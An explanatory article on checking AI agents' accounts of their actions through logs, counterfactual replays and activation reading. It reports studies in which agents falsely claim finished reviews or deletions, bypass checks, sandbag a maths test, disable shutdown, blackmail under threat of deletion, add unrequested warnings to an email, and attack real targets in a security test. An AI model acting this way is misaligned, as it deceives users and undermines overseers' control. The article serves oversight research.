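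They reply that training on reports also improved reports about choices it had not covered, so the models had learned more than a list of facts about particular characters. Atkinson and colleagues add evidence that choices and reports share parts of the network, which makes it less likely that the models describe themselves through a completely separate process. But one stored fact about Macbeth could guide both the choice and the report. The report would then be based on a lasting preference but still miss the listing's mention of Scotland.

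The study by Guo and colleagues is the best evidence that a model can do more than repeat a fixed description of itself, because the model's explanations concerned individual prompts and changed along with its behaviour. But the model may have worked out what it would answer without the hint and compared that with its answer to the full question. This method can correctly identify a factor that changed the answer without any memory of an earlier act.

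This training works only if someone names the right factor. The developer whose coding agent deleted a failing test could ask a model trained this way whether it would still have deleted the test without the instruction to make every test pass. If she asks only why it deleted the test, the model has to find the relevant factor itself. In none of these experiments was a model trained to do that for a single act in a long task. Morris and Plunkett expect stored self-knowledge to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot cover them all.

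## How can an agent's account of one action be checked?

Before asking why an agent took an action, an investigator should check that it took that action. A log of the agent's commands and their results will often show this. The reason is harder to establish, because a log records only what happened, not what would have happened under different conditions. The investigator can test that by rerunning the case with one thing changed and seeing whether the agent still acts the same way. This is called a counterfactual test.

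### Did the agent do what it said?

Agents often report work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

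Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents told to share the job with sub-agents opened more files, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

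The problem is still common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 7.4% presented an unproven cause of a technical problem as established, and only 3.8% misreported an action. The 339 claims don't include errors that no user noticed.

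Many of the false claims came with real evidence, but the evidence was about something else. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" after a health check had passed, but the check was of an older version of the software. An investigator therefore has to confirm that a log entry concerns the same file, version and conditions as the claim. Another model can do much of this work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to find them.

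Agents also report actions they never took. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while trying to clean out an email account and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found misreported actions in 10.3% of the user complaints it analysed.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. In one part of the test, the records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure.

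If the agent planned a step and then reported it as done, its false report may resemble those of the patients who said they had moved a paralysed arm. Other false reports may be careless or deliberately misleading. The log can show that a claim is false, but not which of these explanations applies.

### From the trace to a test

Suppose the log shows that the coding agent deleted the failing test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took such an action. The investigator first reads the reasoning trace for possible causes. The trace may omit or misstate what mattered, but it only has to suggest hypotheses she can test. She then changes the prompt or the agent's surroundings, reruns the case many times, and checks whether the action becomes rarer as each hypothesis predicts.

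*Model Incrimination* applies this method in six settings where models behave in worrying ways. Nobody knows the true cause of the behavior in advance, so the researchers look for several independent experiments that point to the same cause.

In one setting, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, was asked to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work. Errors already in the library blocked it from saving. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its trace often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", but also claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

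Two results support laziness over confusion as the explanation for Kimi's workaround. Kimi used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers described the case in the third person, Kimi never answered that the errors should stay, though a misunderstanding of the task should sometimes have produced that answer.

The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let Kimi choose how widely someone would review its work, and expected it to choose a narrow review more often after using the workaround if it had something to hide. Kimi did not, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't know the user would object, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

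The other settings produced different kinds of explanation. DeepSeek R1 sometimes deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documents about what would happen to a model that scored too well. It often took those documents as an instruction to underperform. *Model Incrimination* also reports that cheating for a higher score was strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones.

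### When the stated motive is not the main one

In a related investigation, Aditya and Gerson compared a model's stated reasons with what it did when they changed the case. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi raised the alarm in 65% of runs, for example by adding a warning to the email.

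Kimi gave many reasons at once, including ethics, the law and the investors' interests. Removing the ethical content from the files lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. But ethics was not the reason Kimi mentioned most often, so ranking the causes by how often Kimi mentioned them would have given the wrong order.

Ethics wasn't the whole explanation either. Kimi raised the alarm in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 23% when it was going to a regulator, and 11% when it was going to landlords. If ethics were the only motive, Kimi would presumably have disclosed the surveillance more evenly across recipients. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several motives together.

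### Self-preservation or confusion?

Some behaviour looks much more sinister than its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an earlier case in which models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, against their instructions. This looked like an attempt to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the instructions stated that the shutdown did, the behaviour disappeared.

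In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider how the situation affected the model's ability to pursue its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Other researchers found that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had a negligible effect on blackmail, so someone who read only the reasoning could easily have picked the wrong cause.

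In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied 12 factors across 11 test settings and 23 models. If a clearer instruction stops an unwanted action, that suggests the original instruction was ambiguous. If a conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators makes the action more common, that suggests misalignment. AISI found both effects, so confusion does not explain every case. About half of the changes in behaviour came from factors relevant to a model pursuing its own goals, and half from factors such as clarifications. This split depends on which factors AISI chose to test. The experiments also don't show why a conflict of goals matters. It might give the model a motive, or just draw its attention to an opportunity.

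### Testing an excuse after a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an AISI security test and acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

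*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for AISI, placed the model in simulated versions of the test. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that belief had been its reason for targeting them, it should have done so less often when told that a target was real.

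AISI (2026) found no such reduction when it told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked in the same situations where it said that doing so would harm real people. These results count against its stated reason. They suggest that the belief either made little difference or was one the model argued itself into because it already leaned towards attacking.

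The replays leave some room for doubt because they were simulations. The model may not have believed the statement that the target was real, and in the replay its disbelief would have been correct. It also answered a separate question in a new computation, so it may have had the relevant knowledge but not used it when it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

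In its assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer models behaved better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the models had been trained better or were aware of being tested. More replays may not settle the disagreement, because a model that recognizes tests may also recognize replays.

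### Explanations given after a mistake is revealed

Another way to investigate a mistake is to show the agent what it got wrong and ask what led to it. How candid and perceptive the answer sounds is a poor guide to how well the model judges. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them which was written by a boy of 17, which by a woman of 28 and which by a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal answer, so a model that associated formal writing with adults would get it wrong. Lee then revealed who had written each answer and asked each model to explain its choices.

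| Model | Correct matches without extra context | Average confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33%. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident of the six models, and it attributed the boy's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. It also gave by far the most self-critical explanations. How often a model gave self-critical explanations seems to depend on how it usually words its explanations as well as on how often it was wrong, since GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate but hardly ever mentioned stereotyping.

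DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been correct, but anyone who had seen its answers and the real ages could have made it, so it isn't evidence that the model had examined how it reached those answers. Lee used only three texts and counted a word stem rather than judging each explanation. Each conversation was separate, so the study doesn't show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its own explanations.

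### A deleted file

Replays can test an agent's explanation. Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up the results folder", and it deletes old_results.csv, which she needed. When she asks why, it says that "old" in the name suggested that nobody was using the file.

She restores everything to its original state and runs the task 30 times. She then renames the file to results.csv and runs the task 30 more times. Finally, she restores the old name, changes the instruction to "sort the files in the results folder into subfolders by date", and runs the task another 30 times.

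| Version | Runs in which the agent deleted the file | Fall in the deletion rate | Approximate 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 30 (60%) | | |
| File renamed | 17 of 30 (57%) | 3 points | −22 to 28 points |
| Instruction clarified | 2 of 30 (7%) | 53 points | 34 to 73 points |

The intervals come from the formula

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30),

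where p₁ is the deletion rate in the original version and p₂ the rate in the changed one. A negative fall is a rise.

The unclear instruction made a large difference, while the file name made little or none on average. The agent's explanation therefore has little support, and the developer should rewrite her instruction before worrying about file names. But 30 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the name. She would need roughly 190 runs of each version to narrow the confidence interval to about 10 percentage points either way.

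She should also check that she changed only what she meant to. If a notes file still refers to "old_results.csv", she hasn't fully removed the cue. Either of two cues can also be enough to prompt the action. The agent might delete the file if either its name or its date makes it look outdated, so changing the name alone would have no effect. Aditya and Gerson found a mild case of this in the investor email. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once they had removed several other motives.

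The wording of the clarification matters too. If the developer had written "don't delete anything", a fall in deletions would show that the agent obeys a ban, but not that it had misunderstood her. She instead states what she wants without mentioning deletion. She could also describe the original request to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether that request permits deleting the file. If the model usually answers yes, a misunderstanding is more likely. If it answers no but still deletes the file when given the task, the problem is more serious.

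### What replays cannot show about the original run

In 12 of the 30 replays with nothing changed, the agent kept the file. It could have kept the file in the original run too, and the developer can't tell from the replays why it deleted it instead. The reason may partly be the random draws that select a model's words.

She can estimate how often the unclear instruction was needed. If clarifying it never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened, the share of deletions that depended on the lack of clarity is

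(18 − 2) / 18 ≈ 89%.

The original deletion was therefore probably one of these, but it might belong to the other 11%. The same calculation for the file name gives (18 − 17) / 18 ≈ 6%, but its assumption is less safe. The word "old" might encourage deletion in some runs and make the agent more careful in others, since old results can be worth keeping. These effects would cancel out in the average, as opposite reactions to the spilled coffee could have in the job-applicant experiment. The agent might then have been right about the original run, even though renaming the file barely changed the number of deletions.

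The developer can get closer to the original run by restarting it from different points. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 60% of replays that start from the beginning, but in 95% of those that start just after it wrote "this looks like leftover data" in its trace. Then that sentence, or something the agent had worked out by then, probably mattered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends this kind of search for long tasks, where changing every possible factor would take too much work.

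These checks require the full conversation, a copy of the files as they were at the time and access to the same version of the model. If the agent used live websites or other outside services, their contents may have changed. The developer can have another language model simulate their responses, but the replay will then differ from the original in ways she may not notice.

### Reading the activations behind the original action

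Replaying the situation produces a new action, but running the model on the original text reproduces its original activations. If the developer has the complete text, including any hidden reasoning, someone with access to the model's internals can examine its state just before it deleted the file. Tools that translate activations into text make this state easier to read.

These tools can best help explain one action by suggesting what to test next, because they did not help observers in the CHIVE experiments predict which changes to a prompt would matter. Suppose a tool's description of the activations just before the deletion mentions duplicate data, but the agent's trace and later explanation do not. The developer could then change the file's contents so they no longer match another file's, and run the task 30 more times.
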